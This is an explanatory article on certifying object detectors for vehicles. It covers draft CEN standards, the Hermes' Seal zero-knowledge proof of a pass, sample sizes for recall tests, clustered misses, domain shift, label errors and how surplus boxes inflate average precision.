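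The European Commission's *Recital 74* page explains that the appropriate level of performance depends on the system's purpose and on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The second test compares the system with other systems, not with a tolerable rate of harm. If the best available detectors miss one distant pedestrian in five, a new one that does the same meets that test. US regulators also rely on comparison. Most radiology software reaches the market after its manufacturer shows that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale.

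CEN's draft European standard on computer vision is the only one of these documents that deals with matching. It says that evaluators need to set out how they match predicted boxes with ground-truth boxes before they calculate a score, and its section on individual tasks is meant to supply the procedure. It describes 0.5 as the typical IoU threshold. Its purpose is to standardise measurement, and it leaves the choice and weighting of metrics to the context of use. It also warns that good scores do not by themselves guarantee stable performance in every setting.

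Two of the draft's definitions could affect pass marks. The draft calculates average precision without raising each precision value to the highest value at any greater recall, a step that COCO's program includes. For the ten-pedestrian example, this gives 0.700 instead of 0.711. The draft also recommends a score called detection accuracy, TP / (TP + FN + FP), for tasks such as finding all pedestrians around an automated vehicle. Like the standard LRP error, it gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight. The ten-pedestrian detector, with 8 true positives, 2 misses and 4 false alarms, scores 8 / 14 = 0.57. A detector with 8 true positives, 4 misses and 2 false alarms would score the same.

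CEN's catalogue entry gives March 2027 as the publication date. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes a companion draft on accuracy, which covers AI systems in general, regardless of sector. The computer-vision draft is also expected to include information on the typical range of each score. Manufacturers may start to treat those ranges as pass marks, although the ranges would only describe what detectors usually achieve.

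## A proposed vehicle test that proves a pass cryptographically

Hermes' Seal, which Hasan and colleagues proposed in March 2026, fills part of the gap that the standards leave. It specifies a matching rule for vehicle detectors and lets a vehicle prove that it reached an authority's pass marks. Three of the four authors work at NIST, the US standards institute, but Hermes' Seal is a research proposal, not a NIST standard.

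Hasan and colleagues propose a test in which the authority checks a proof instead of collecting the detector's boxes and counting the matches itself, because a model's outputs on a test set can reveal trade secrets. The authority issues a set of challenge images, the vehicle runs its detector on them, and its computer generates a short proof that the detections reached the pass marks. The authority can check the proof without seeing the boxes, and so can another vehicle. Hasan and colleagues expect cars to warn one another about hazards such as a cyclist hidden behind a building, and the receiving car needs a reason to trust the sender's detector.

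### Proving something without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Quisquater, Guillou and Berson illustrate the idea in *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children* with a cave whose entrance forks into two passages. Both look like dead ends, but a hidden door joins them at the back and opens only when someone says the magic words.

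Mick Ali wants to show a reporter that he knows the words without saying them. He walks into one passage while the reporter waits outside. The reporter then comes to the fork, flips a coin and calls out which passage Mick must come out of. If Mick knows the words, he can always obey. If he doesn't, he has a one-in-two chance each time, and about a one-in-a-trillion chance of succeeding forty times in a row. After forty successes, the reporter has good reason to believe him without having heard the words.

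A film of the forty rounds would not convince anyone else, because Mick and the reporter could have agreed on the coin flips beforehand. A car also can't play forty rounds with every vehicle it passes. Hermes' Seal therefore uses a non-interactive proof, a single message that anyone can check. It uses the Groth16 method, which produces proofs of about 128 bytes.

NIST describes zero-knowledge proofs in terms of a public "instance" and a secret "witness". In its example, the instance is a large number and the witness is its two prime factors. In Hermes' Seal, the instance includes the ground truth, the thresholds, the pass marks and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the challenge images. The witness is the list of detections.

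To use Groth16, the authority rewrites its pass rule as a circuit, a long list of n equations over whole numbers. Each equation contains one multiplication. For example, x × (x − 1) = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1, so x can represent a yes-or-no answer. The vehicle must show that it has values satisfying all n equations.

Checking the equations one by one would reveal the values, so the method combines them. It gives equation i a number rᵢ and builds three polynomials A, B and C such that A(rᵢ) × B(rᵢ) = C(rᵢ) exactly when equation i holds. All n equations hold only if some polynomial H satisfies

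A(x) × B(x) − C(x) = H(x) × (x − r₁)(x − r₂)…(x − rₙ)

Two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, so testing this identity at one secret random point exposes almost any false claim.

The secret point serves the same purpose as the reporter's coin flips, and anyone who knows it can forge proofs. Hasan and colleagues trust the authority to generate the keys and then destroy the secret numbers, and they list this trust as a limitation. Several independent parties could generate the keys together, or the authority could choose a proof method that needs no such secret, though its proofs would typically be larger.

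### The pass rule

Hermes' Seal uses COCO's greedy matching with a minimum IoU of, for example, 0.5. A detection must also have the right class and reach a minimum confidence. The detector passes if it reaches the authority's precision and recall marks and finds every object the authority has labelled safety-critical, such as a pedestrian or a red light.

The algorithm turns this into equations as follows:

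1. It compares the hash of the challenge images with a stored value.
2. For each image, it checks that the detections run from most to least confident. The vehicle sorts them beforehand, because checking the order of 16 boxes takes only 15 comparisons, while sorting them inside the proof would take many more equations.
3. It goes down the list. Whenever a detection matches an object that has no partner yet, it adds one to the count of true positives, TP. If the object is safety-critical, it also adds one to a second count.
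4. The image passes if TP is at least the precision mark times M, the number of detections, and at least the recall mark times K, the number of objects. The second count must also equal the number of safety-critical objects.
5. The final result is 1 (pass) if every image passed and 0 (fail) otherwise.
6. The vehicle publishes a commitment, which is a hash of its detections mixed with a secret number. It cannot swap the detections afterwards, and the authority can demand to see them in an audit.

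Step 4 multiplies the marks instead of dividing TP, because division is awkward in this kind of arithmetic. Multiplying also avoids a recall of 0/0 in an image with no objects. In such an image, the recall condition holds automatically, but a single false alarm makes the image fail.

The algorithm does not specify which object a detection matches when several qualify, whereas COCO's rule is to choose the one with the highest IoU. It also counts every listed box in M, so the vehicle has to remove boxes below the minimum confidence or they will count as false alarms. A vehicle can generate a valid proof of a fail, so whoever checks the proof must also check that the result is a pass.

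### Every image, or the whole set

The written description of the rule is ambiguous because it first requires the marks "for each image" and then requires the conditions to hold "for the dataset". The algorithm requires every image to pass, which can give a different result from applying the conditions to the dataset as a whole.

Suppose five images contain four objects each, and the recall mark is 0.75:

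| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects found | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 15 of 20 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

The detector passes if the evaluators pool all the objects, but it fails under the algorithm because it found nothing in the last image. A detector that found three objects in each image would pass both ways.

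The per-image rule has an advantage here. If the fifth image shows a street at night, the detector may be unable to detect objects in the dark, and the pooled recall doesn't show this.

But the rule gets harder to satisfy as the test gets longer. If a detector passes 99% of images, and the images are independent, it passes five in a row 95% of the time but 1,000 in a row only about 4 times in 100,000. An authority that adds images to get better evidence therefore also raises the standard.

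Even a detector well above the mark would usually fail. Suppose it finds each object with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It finds at least three objects in 94.8% of images that contain four, so it reaches a recall mark of 0.75 in all 100 such images only about once in 200 attempts. If the evaluators pooled the 400 objects, it would almost certainly pass.

The mark's strictness also depends on the number of objects. A recall mark of 0.75 allows one miss among four objects but none among three. Hasan and colleagues give "Must detect 99 % of pedestrians" as an example of a standard an authority might set. Applied to each image separately, this standard requires detecting every pedestrian in any image with fewer than 100.

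An authority could keep most of the advantage by setting pooled marks and limiting the number of failed images. If it required 980 of 1,000 images to pass, a detector that passes 99% of images would meet this requirement more than 99% of the time, and one that passes 97% would usually fail. The algorithm would need only a small change to count the images that pass.

### The trial

Hasan and colleagues tried the test on five images with 20 objects, five of them safety-critical. The detector output 16 boxes, of which 15 matched an object and one was a false alarm:

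precision = 15 / 16 = 0.94

recall = 15 / 20 = 0.75

It found only four of the five safety-critical objects, so it failed whatever the marks were. Five images say little about a detector, but they were enough to time the proof. These are averages over 100 runs on a computer with an Intel Core Ultra 9 processor and an NVIDIA RTX 4070 graphics card:

| Program | Preparing the values | Generating the proof | Checking the proof |
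|---|---|---|---|
| SnarkJS (JavaScript) | 479 ms | 2,132 ms | 1,405 ms |
| Rapidsnark (C++) | 81 ms | 141 ms | 41 ms |
| Rapidsnark on the graphics card | 33 ms | 54 ms | 20 ms |

The fastest version produces a proof in 87 ms. The 8 ms in the paper's abstract is for a simpler proof about the distance to a stop sign. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of equations, so 1,000 similar images would take roughly 17 seconds, which is fast enough for a periodic test. Crowded scenes would take longer, because 50 detections and 50 objects make 2,500 possible pairs in one image.

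### What the proof covers

A valid proof shows that the vehicle had a list of boxes that gives the stated result when matched with the ground truth under the authority's rule, but not that a detector produced the boxes.

A manufacturer could easily cheat, because the ground truth is public and the vehicle needs it to compute the proof. The manufacturer could copy the ground-truth boxes into the list, give each one a confidence of 1, and generate a valid proof of perfect precision and recall without running a detector. The hash of the images wouldn't prevent this, because the algorithm compares it only with a stored value, not with the boxes.

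A manufacturer could also keep the real boxes and change their scores. In the earlier example of two overlapping objects, COCO's rule counted one or both objects as found, depending on which box had the higher score. The algorithm checks that the scores are in descending order, but not that they came from the detector.

Hasan and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that the vehicle's perception system could supply favourable inputs. Elsewhere they describe a verified proof as assurance that the detector's computation was correct, which overstates what the proof shows.

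The authority could prevent copying by releasing the images first and the ground truth only after the vehicle has published its commitment. A manufacturer could still have people label the images, or run a much larger model in a laboratory. A short deadline would rule out human labelling more easily than the larger model.

The proof also depends on the authority writing the right equations. In the stop-sign application, the written rule counts a car as safe if it has detected the sign with enough confidence and is far enough away. The circuit also outputs "safe" when the confidence is too low. A car five metres from a stop sign that it detected with too little confidence is unsafe under the written rule, but it could still generate a valid proof that it is safe.

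### Proof of execution

Hasan and colleagues propose addressing false inputs with a proof of execution, which is evidence that a particular program ran on a particular device and produced a particular output. They suggest building it on a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that the device's ordinary software cannot read or alter, but leave this to future work.

Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, describe the usual procedure:

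1. The verifier sends a fresh random number and names the program to run.
2. The device runs the program while its protected part watches for interference and aborts the run if it detects any.
3. If the program finishes, the protected part signs a record of the random number, the program, its input and its output.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the record with what it expected.

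The random number stops a device from replaying an old result. Ordinary remote attestation shows only which software is on the device, not what the device then computes.

Kiri and colleagues built a working system that runs a 76-kilobyte image classifier on a small ARM board. Protecting the run added 0.83 ms to a computation of about 1.16 seconds, and signing the proof took another 230 ms. A car's detector is far larger and normally runs on a graphics processor. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) notes that researchers have explored proofs of execution mainly in embedded systems.

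The trust assumptions would also have to change. Kiri and colleagues trust the company that provides the model because it can already choose the model and so gains nothing by cheating. In a certification test, that company is the manufacturer, which gains a great deal from a pass. It could write a program that recognises the challenge images and outputs stored answers, and the proof of execution would still be valid, so the authority would have to inspect the program first. Kiri and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the chip, which a manufacturer with its own test vehicles could attempt.

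*Attestable Audits* (2025) instead runs the entire benchmark inside a trusted execution environment, which publishes the result with hashes of the model and the test code and keeps the model and test data confidential. In a vehicle test, this would hide the ground truth from the manufacturer. It would also make the zero-knowledge proof largely unnecessary, since the same hardware could count the matches.

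A third option is a zero-knowledge proof of the detector's whole computation. Hasan and colleagues rejected this as too slow for a moving car because one run of VGG16, an older image classifier, takes 20 to 30 seconds. At that speed, 1,000 images would take six to eight hours, which might be acceptable for an annual test, although a vehicle's detector could well take longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates the technique as still needing research for the largest AI models, which are much larger than detectors, because generating proofs for them takes orders of magnitude too much computation.

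The authority could also rerun part of the test itself. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) analyses tests in which the model's owner does most of the work and the evaluator checks a random sample. Suppose a manufacturer claims that 99% of 10,000 images pass when only 98% do. It must have falsified at least 100 results, and rerunning the detector on 300 random images would give the authority about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

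This would reveal the detector's boxes on only 300 images. Couteau and colleagues assume that the evaluator collects the test data after training ends and that the model doesn't change afterward. The authority would therefore need fresh images for each test and a way to confirm that the detector it reruns is the one in the cars.

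## What a pass on one dataset says about use

Even if nobody has tampered with the boxes, the test score only estimates the detector's true recall, which is the share of objects it would find across all the scenes where it will be used. The estimate can be far off if the test set is small, or if its images resemble one another, come from the wrong places or are mislabeled.

### What 100 pedestrians can show

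Take a test with 100 pedestrians and a recall mark of 0.99, so that a detector passes if it misses at most one. If its true recall is r and each pedestrian is an independent trial, then

P(pass) = r^100 + 100 × (1 − r) × r^99

The two terms are the chances of no misses and of exactly one miss. A detector with a true recall of 0.95 misses five times as many people as the mark allows, yet it passes about 4% of the time. A detector with a true recall of exactly 0.99 fails about 26% of the time.

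Suppose the authority instead wants evidence that the true recall is at least 0.99. A detector with a recall of exactly 0.99 finds n objects in a row with probability 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So finding all of 299 objects is evidence, at 95% confidence, that the recall is at least 0.99. As a rule of thumb, the number of objects needed is 3 divided by the tolerated miss rate, or about 3,000 for a recall of 0.999.

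A rule that allows no misses rejects many good detectors. A longer test can allow a few misses and give the same assurance:

| Misses allowed | Objects needed | Chance of passing if true recall is 0.995 | Chance of passing if true recall is 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 99.9% |

### Setting the mark on a confidence bound

An authority can build this caution into any pass mark by applying it to a lower confidence bound instead of the raw score. The 95% lower bound is the lowest true recall at which a result this good would still turn up at least 5% of the time. For a mark of 0.90, the detector then has to find more objects than 90%, and the extra shrinks as the test grows:

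| Objects in the test | Needed for a raw score of 0.90 | Needed for a lower bound of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 916 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,050 |

A small test now puts the manufacturer at a disadvantage, which it can reduce by collecting more data. A detector that finds 93 of 100 objects doesn't pass, but the result doesn't show that it is below the mark either. Patel and Jung therefore use upper and lower bounds and allow three outcomes: the data show that the detector meets the target, show that it doesn't, or are insufficient to tell.

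### When misses come in runs

These calculations treat every object or frame as an independent trial. In Pai's runway example, the detector has a recall of 0.90 per frame. If its misses are independent, the 6-of-12 confirmation rule fails on about 5 approaches in 100,000. If it has the same recall but misses a sign in either all 12 frames or none, the rule fails on one approach in ten.

Real detectors probably fall between these extremes. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates misses with a two-state chain, in which an object is either detected or lost and has a fixed chance of switching at each step. The share of time lost and the average length of a loss are separate settings. With the share held at 0.1, the chain gives these failure rates for the 6-of-12 rule:

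| Average run of misses | Rule fails |
|---|---|
| 1.1 frames (independent misses) | 0.005% |
| 3 frames | 3.0% |
| 10 frames | 8.1% |
| All 12 frames or none | 10% |

Runs of only three frames on average already put the failure rate at about 150 times Pai's limit of 2 in 10,000.

Pai accepts that real frames are not independent, but also defends the independence assumption by arguing that a detector with random misses lies between one that is always right and one that is always wrong, so requirements derived from random misses are the least that a detector must meet. But a detector whose misses come in long runs also lies between those extremes, and it can reach a recall of 0.9 and still fail far too often. The method therefore depends on the later check against realistic sequences.

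Misses are likely to come in runs because whatever hides an object in one frame probably hides it in the next. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show a KITTI recording in which a distant car ahead disappears for three time steps and then returns. They suspect the causes are the distance and the car's black surface, which absorbs laser light.

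They also work out how this affects a tracker, the program that links detections over time. Suppose the tracker assigns a 99.9% probability to the car's existence, and the detector then misses the car three times in a row. If the tracker treats misses as independent, with a 5% chance each, the probability drops to 11%. If it allows for misses that persist, the probability drops only to 87.5%. In their experiments, however, allowing for persistent misses raised the tracking score only from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weak detector and from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong one. The gain may be small because their tracker already handled blocked views separately.

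Other measurements also suggest that misses cluster:

- *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) reports on a lidar detector that processes recordings after the drive. It completely missed about 5,100 of 1.03 million labelled vehicles. Half of those had fewer than five laser points on them, and they tended to be vehicles that stayed in view only briefly.
- *Following the Flow* (2026) measures the longest run of misses for each small target in recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness. Earlier detectors found targets in short bursts separated by long gaps.
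- Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, measured how long detectors take to pick up a new object in video. Most of the methods they tested greatly increased the delay while average precision hardly changed.

*Albireo* (2026) describes visible objects that fall below the confidence threshold for a frame because of blur or partial occlusion. Its software carries the old box forward for at most two missed frames. Carrying boxes for five or eight frames made the results worse because outdated boxes lingered. A tracker can therefore repair short gaps, but long ones need a better detector.

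How long a gap is dangerous depends on the situation. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a stopped car ahead. The tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. With independent misses at a rate of 0.1, the chance of missing 14 given frames in a row is 1 in 100 trillion. In the chain with ten-frame runs, the chance is about 1 in 40. *TRIM* (2026) points out that the planner also gets no warning, because a missed object leaves nothing in the output.

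No single formula linking single-frame errors to runs of errors fits every cause. *The missing link* (2021), a template for safety arguments about perception, lets the formula vary with the conditions. Rain may disturb each frame differently, but a car that reflects little laser light does so in every frame. Testers can avoid choosing a formula by reporting each object's longest run of misses, which they can read directly from the matched boxes.

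### Operational design domains

Recall is an average over whatever conditions the test images show:

recall = sum over conditions of (share of objects in the condition × recall in that condition)

Suppose a detector finds 95% of pedestrians by day and 70% at night. On a test set where 80% of pedestrians appear in daylight, its recall is 0.90. In a winter city where half of pedestrians appear after dark, the same detector's recall is 0.825.

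An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system is supposed to work, such as types of road, weather and times of day. A dataset can support a claim about a domain only if it covers those conditions, and a single overall score also requires them to appear in roughly the same proportions as in use. KITTI was recorded on daytime drives in Germany, so its results give very little evidence of how a detector performs in snow or tropical rain.

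The domain is hard to write down. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the range of each parameter from the relations between parameters, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Experts can often state the ranges, but some of the relations are almost impossible to define in advance. A list that includes both "rain" and "night" doesn't show whether the test set contains any rainy nights.

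Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition gets a bell-shaped score that is 1 at that point and falls off with distance. For a new condition, the scores combine as

affinity = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

If two recorded conditions give scores of 0.5 and 0.4, the affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The new condition belongs to the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold. If a condition known to be outside the domain also reaches the threshold, the method narrows the nearby bells until that condition's affinity falls below it.

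A domain drawn around the recorded data could be used to warn a vehicle that conditions no longer resemble those in the recordings. It is less useful for interpreting a score, because the number of times a condition appears in the recordings doesn't affect the domain's shape. With a thousand sunny drives and one foggy drive, the domain can cover sun and fog equally, while recall on those recordings would depend almost entirely on the sunny drives. The domain also can't reveal conditions that the developers forgot to record.

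Pai adds that the mix of inputs can drift after approval, and a miss rate holds only while that mix stays stable. Pai also wants the domain to include abnormal and borderline images, since failures on those often result from engineers defining the domain too narrowly.

### Testing each condition separately

In a study published in October 2026, Patel and Jung examined whether a detector that meets a target under one condition still meets it under another. In ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard, a triggering condition is a circumstance that can set off a hazardous reaction. Patel and Jung treated long distance and rain as potential triggering conditions, and used a change of dataset as a comparison.

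Patel and Jung's detector was a group of four PointPillars networks, a common lidar design, trained separately to find cars. A box is uncertain if the four disagree about its position or about whether a car is there. The system rejects boxes whose uncertainty is above a threshold, and the target is a limit on the average share of wrong boxes per frame among those it keeps. Patel and Jung chose the threshold on data from one condition so that there was at most a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, then applied it unchanged to another condition. They used 3,769 frames from KITTI and 6,019 from nuScenes, and repeated the experiment with five random splits of the data.

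They fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, along with looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration. Counting each frame as independent, they found:

- At the 1% limit, one type of threshold chosen on nuScenes failed on KITTI in all five divisions.
- At 10%, thresholds chosen at short range failed at long range, and thresholds chosen in clear weather failed in rain. Each of these happened in at least four of the five divisions for at least one type of threshold.
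- Where a threshold from another condition did meet the 1% limit, it kept at most 29% of the correct boxes.

On KITTI, 76% of the detector's boxes at long range were wrong before any rejection, compared with 34% at short range. With one threshold chosen for the 10% limit, 17% of the accepted boxes were wrong in rain, compared with 9% in clear weather. Yet the usual measure of how well uncertainty separates right boxes from wrong ones was slightly better in rain, so a developer who watched only that measure would have missed the problem.

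But frames from one drive are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted each recorded sequence as one trial, only 5 of 240 tests were conclusive, and all five were passes at the 10% limit. Showing that a detector meets the 1% limit requires at least 299 independent sequences to choose a threshold and 368 more to test it, with no errors in any of them. A 0.1% limit requires 2,995 just to choose the threshold. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences, only 24 of them in daytime rain, and KITTI's has 45. Both are therefore too small to confirm a 1% limit, even in good weather.

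The study's exact error rates may not carry over to other detectors. The nuScenes networks had only about half the usual training, and the group's boxes matched just 40% of the labelled cars in nuScenes. The study limits wrong boxes but not missed cars, and Patel and Jung say a safety argument needs a second target for those.

Testing each condition separately raises the amount of data needed. Showing a recall of at least 0.99 with 95% confidence in one condition takes 299 objects without a miss. To be 95% confident about ten conditions at once, an authority can allow each a 0.5% chance of error, which takes 528 objects per condition without a miss, or 5,280 in all. Testers can stage or seek out rare conditions to get enough examples, as long as they don't pool the results into one total.

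### From Italy to the United States

A new location can undo a good score. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, trained 35 versions of nine kinds of detector to find two types of landmine lying on the ground. The training images came from Italy, and the tests used separate images from Italy and images from the United States, with different vegetation, slopes and camera angles. They set each confidence threshold on Italian validation images and kept it for both tests. All 35 detectors lost recall in the United States, some far more than others:

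| Detector | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Precision, Italy | Precision, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12, small | 0.847 | 0.397 | 0.918 | 0.459 |
| YOLO26, small | 0.811 | 0.188 | 0.900 | 0.591 |
| RF-DETR, large | 0.805 | 0.675 | 0.932 | 0.883 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0.785 | 0.575 | 0.901 | 0.859 |
| D-FINE, extra large | 0.764 | 0.361 | 0.911 | 0.978 |

If the pass mark were a recall of 0.80 on the Italian images, the small YOLO26 would pass and Faster R-CNN would fail, even though Faster R-CNN found three times as many mines as the small YOLO26 on the United States images. A precision mark could also mislead, since D-FINE's precision rose while its recall fell by more than half. Average precision at an IoU of 0.5 fell for every detector, so the fixed threshold does not explain the whole drop.

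The comparison cannot show what caused the drop, because the place, ground, viewpoint and look of the mines all changed together. The mines were also inert or replicas, and the test images came from only six folders of Italian video and ten of American. Still, the drop is consistent with older work. Lekhak and colleagues cite a drone study of one of the same mines in which accuracy fell from 99.3% on a partly withheld test set to 71.5% on a completely withheld one.

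### Errors in the ground truth

Labelling mistakes can move a score in either direction. If annotators overlook 50 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test set, a perfect detector gets a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.95.

The pedestrians missing from the labels are likely to be the distant or badly lit ones, which detectors also tend to miss. If a detector finds 930 of the 950 labelled pedestrians and 20 of the 50 unlabelled ones, its measured recall is 0.979 but its true recall is 0.95, so it would wrongly pass a mark of 0.97.

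False labels have the opposite effect and can make a good detector fail. If 1% of the labelled "pedestrians" are really posters or shadows, a perfect detector has only about a 5% chance of getting through 299 of them without an apparent miss. A test for 99% recall therefore needs labels that are much more than 99% accurate.

Lekhak and colleagues relabelled every image in the original version of their landmine dataset and found that the old labels were often wrong. Across the Italian images, the old labels had a precision of 62.1% and a recall of 51.1% when measured against the new ones at an IoU of 0.5. Five sizes of YOLOv8 trained on the new labels had a mean average precision of 87.5% on the Italian test images under the new labels. The same predicted boxes scored 43.0% under the old labels.

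In the American part, the old labels had the two mine types swapped. Swapping them back raised the score of the same boxes from 10.5% to 38.2%, and the new labels gave 42.9%. The labeling error caused most of the apparent collapse in a new country, but a large real drop remained.

Lekhak and colleagues acknowledge that the new labels are also imperfect. YOLOv8 models trained on the old labels scored 69.4% against the old labels and 60.4% against the new ones, so any score partly measures whether a detector has learned the annotators' habits.

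Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024), in *Label Convergence*, tried to estimate the highest score a detector can reach when labels contradict each other. They took 5,000 images from LVIS that two people had labelled separately, treated one person's boxes as detections and the other's as ground truth, and calculated mean average precision over COCO's ten IoU thresholds. They swapped the roles at random and repeated the calculation on 1,000 random subsets. The result was between 62.6% and 67.5%, and one of the best detectors at the time, Co-DETR, scored 66.8% on the same images. They concluded that the labels now limit scores on LVIS more than the models do.

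The range is better read as one annotator's score against another than as a hard ceiling. Suppose two annotators each overlook a random 10% of objects. Graded against each other, both have a precision and recall of 0.90, but a perfect detector graded against either has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.90. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst accept that a model could exceed their limit if one labelling habit dominates the dataset. The average also includes very strict IoU thresholds, so it is a poor guide to the best possible recall at an IoU of 0.5.

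Their estimates for other datasets are higher for document page layout, at 80% to 84%, and lower for chest X-ray findings, at 44% to 50% with a looser IoU threshold of 0.4. These come from a less direct method, which converts a statistic of agreement between several annotators into average precision. The best detectors still scored well below both ranges.

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst compared COCO's original labels with a later relabelling of five classes and found that the two versions agreed at only about 28%. They had good reasons not to treat this as a limit on detector performance. The two teams had followed different instructions, some label files did not match their images, and suspiciously many boxes were identical, as if copied. The figure shows little about human error, but it is a warning that any recall reported for people in COCO depends on which set of labels the evaluator downloaded.

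Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst recommend giving labellers clearer instructions and having several people label at least part of every test set. Evaluators should resolve disagreements about the labels before anyone sees the detector's output. If they re-examine only the objects that a detector missed, they may delete some false labels but will never find a pedestrian the labellers overlooked, so recall can only go up.

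## Raising the score without detecting better

Surplus boxes can easily inflate a detector's average precision (AP) even when it finds objects no better than before. They inflate precision and recall at a fixed threshold much less, but a manufacturer can still raise those scores by choosing the settings after seeing the results or by testing on the same images too often.

### Why late false alarms are free

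If a detector finds eight of ten objects and ranks those eight correct boxes first, its AP is 0.802. Adding ninety false boxes with lower confidence doesn't change the score, because AP averages precision over a series of recall levels, and false boxes ranked below every correct one don't affect the precision at any of them.

Suppose that one of the ninety boxes, at rank 60, hits a ninth object after all. Precision at that point is 9 / 60 = 0.15, and ten more recall levels (0.81 to 0.90) now count 0.15 instead of 0:

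AP = (81 + 10 × 0.15) / 101 = 0.817

The AP has gone up, even though precision over all the boxes is only 9 / 98 = 0.09.

This works in general because greedy matching never revises a pair. A new box at the bottom of the list cannot change the results above it, so it can only raise AP or leave it unchanged. A developer who wants a high AP therefore has an incentive to hedge by adding low-confidence boxes or labels that might match something. These only need to rank below the correct boxes in the whole test set. A surplus box with a score of 0.10 in one image can lower AP if a correct box in another image scores 0.05.

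*Probabilistic Object Detection* showed how much this condition matters by giving every object in COCO's 5,000 validation images a perfect box and then adding perfect copies. When the copies had the same confidence as the originals and came directly after them in the file, mean average precision (mAP) fell to slightly above 1/n, where n is the number of boxes per object. When the originals had 100% confidence and the copies 90%, mAP stayed perfect however many copies there were.

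The same work also ran real detectors at two confidence thresholds:

| Detector | Threshold | mAP | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-300 | 0.5 | 15.0% | 8,999 | 4,746 | 0.65 |
| SSD-300 | 0.05 | 19.3% | 21,961 | 324,067 | 0.06 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.5 | 29.7% | 17,390 | 7,728 | 0.69 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.05 | 30.1% | 23,447 | 50,074 | 0.32 |

Lowering the threshold did find more objects, so the higher mAP partly reflects those extra detections. But SSD-300 gained about 13,000 hits while adding about 319,000 false alarms, and its mAP reflected only the extra hits. These hits are counted with the paper's own matching rule, which has no minimum IoU.

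### Hedging in position and in label

*Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) studies hedging in instance segmentation, where a network outlines each object pixel by pixel instead of drawing a box. These outlines are also scored with AP. The paper distinguishes spatial hedging, which means outputting several slightly shifted versions of one prediction, from category hedging, which means putting several labels on the same prediction, such as "car" and "truck" on one vehicle.

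Both kinds can arise without any intent to cheat. In many networks, training assigns the same object to several neighbouring positions in the image, so that another position can find it if the central one fails. Duplicate removal is supposed to delete the extra boxes, but newer versions only lower their scores and keep nearly all of them. With one network, switching from ordinary duplicate removal to one of these newer versions added 5 hits and 286 false alarms, and AP did not penalise the false alarms. Duplicate removal also usually compares only boxes of the same class, so it leaves the "truck" box on top of the "car" box.

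Developers have noticed that hedging raises a detector's score. DETR, a well-known detector, makes 100 proposals per image and marks most of them as background. Its developers found that replacing "background" with the next most likely class raised mAP by 2 points. As Jena and colleagues point out, the detector then reports 100 objects in every image.

Detectors with similar AP can differ greatly in this way. On COCO, the older Mask R-CNN had an AP of 37.2% and SOLOv2 had 37.6%, but their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 38.4% and 20.8%. A third system, QueryInst, had an AP of 37.5% and averaged 2.78 wrongly labelled predictions per object.

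Jena and colleagues' remedy uses a separate map that gives every pixel a class. The program goes through the predictions in order, keeps one only if enough of its area is still unclaimed pixels of its class, and then marks those pixels as taken. On COCO this doubled SOLOv2's F1 to 43.3% but cut its AP to 34.7%. They regard the lost AP as acceptable because it comes from the low-precision end of the curve. That is reasonable for most users, but that end contains a few real objects that a rescue team might want. The method needs the map, which can come from an off-the-shelf network or be learnt alongside the outlines, but its removal step ran about six times faster than the ordinary one.

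### Better AP from a worse ranking

When all classes share a limit on detections per image, as on LVIS, developers have another way to raise AP. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* gives an example with a limit of two, in which a detector has three boxes in an image, two for class A that are certainly correct and one for class B that has an 80% chance of being correct. Keeping the two most confident boxes gives class A an AP of 1 and class B an AP of 0, for an average of 0.5. Replacing one class A box with the class B box lowers class A's AP to 0.5 but raises class B's expected AP to 0.8, for an average of 0.65. If class A were pedestrians, the detector would score higher by discarding a correct detection of a pedestrian.

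The trick works on real data. On LVIS, researchers kept only the 10,000 highest-scoring boxes of each class across the whole dataset before applying the usual limit of 300 per image. This removed some boxes of common classes and made room for less confident boxes of rare classes. Without any change to the detector, AP rose from 22.6% to 23.8% overall and from 12.6% to 15.5% for rare classes. They note that a typical new method at a leading conference improves AP by about as much.

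Some published gains in AP largely reflected the scoring rules rather than better detection. Under the usual scoring, three training methods designed for rare classes raised AP by 1.7 to 2.4 points. When the limit on detections applied to each class instead of each image, they raised it by only 0.3 to 0.8. A larger network's gain fell less, from 3.9 points to 3.2.

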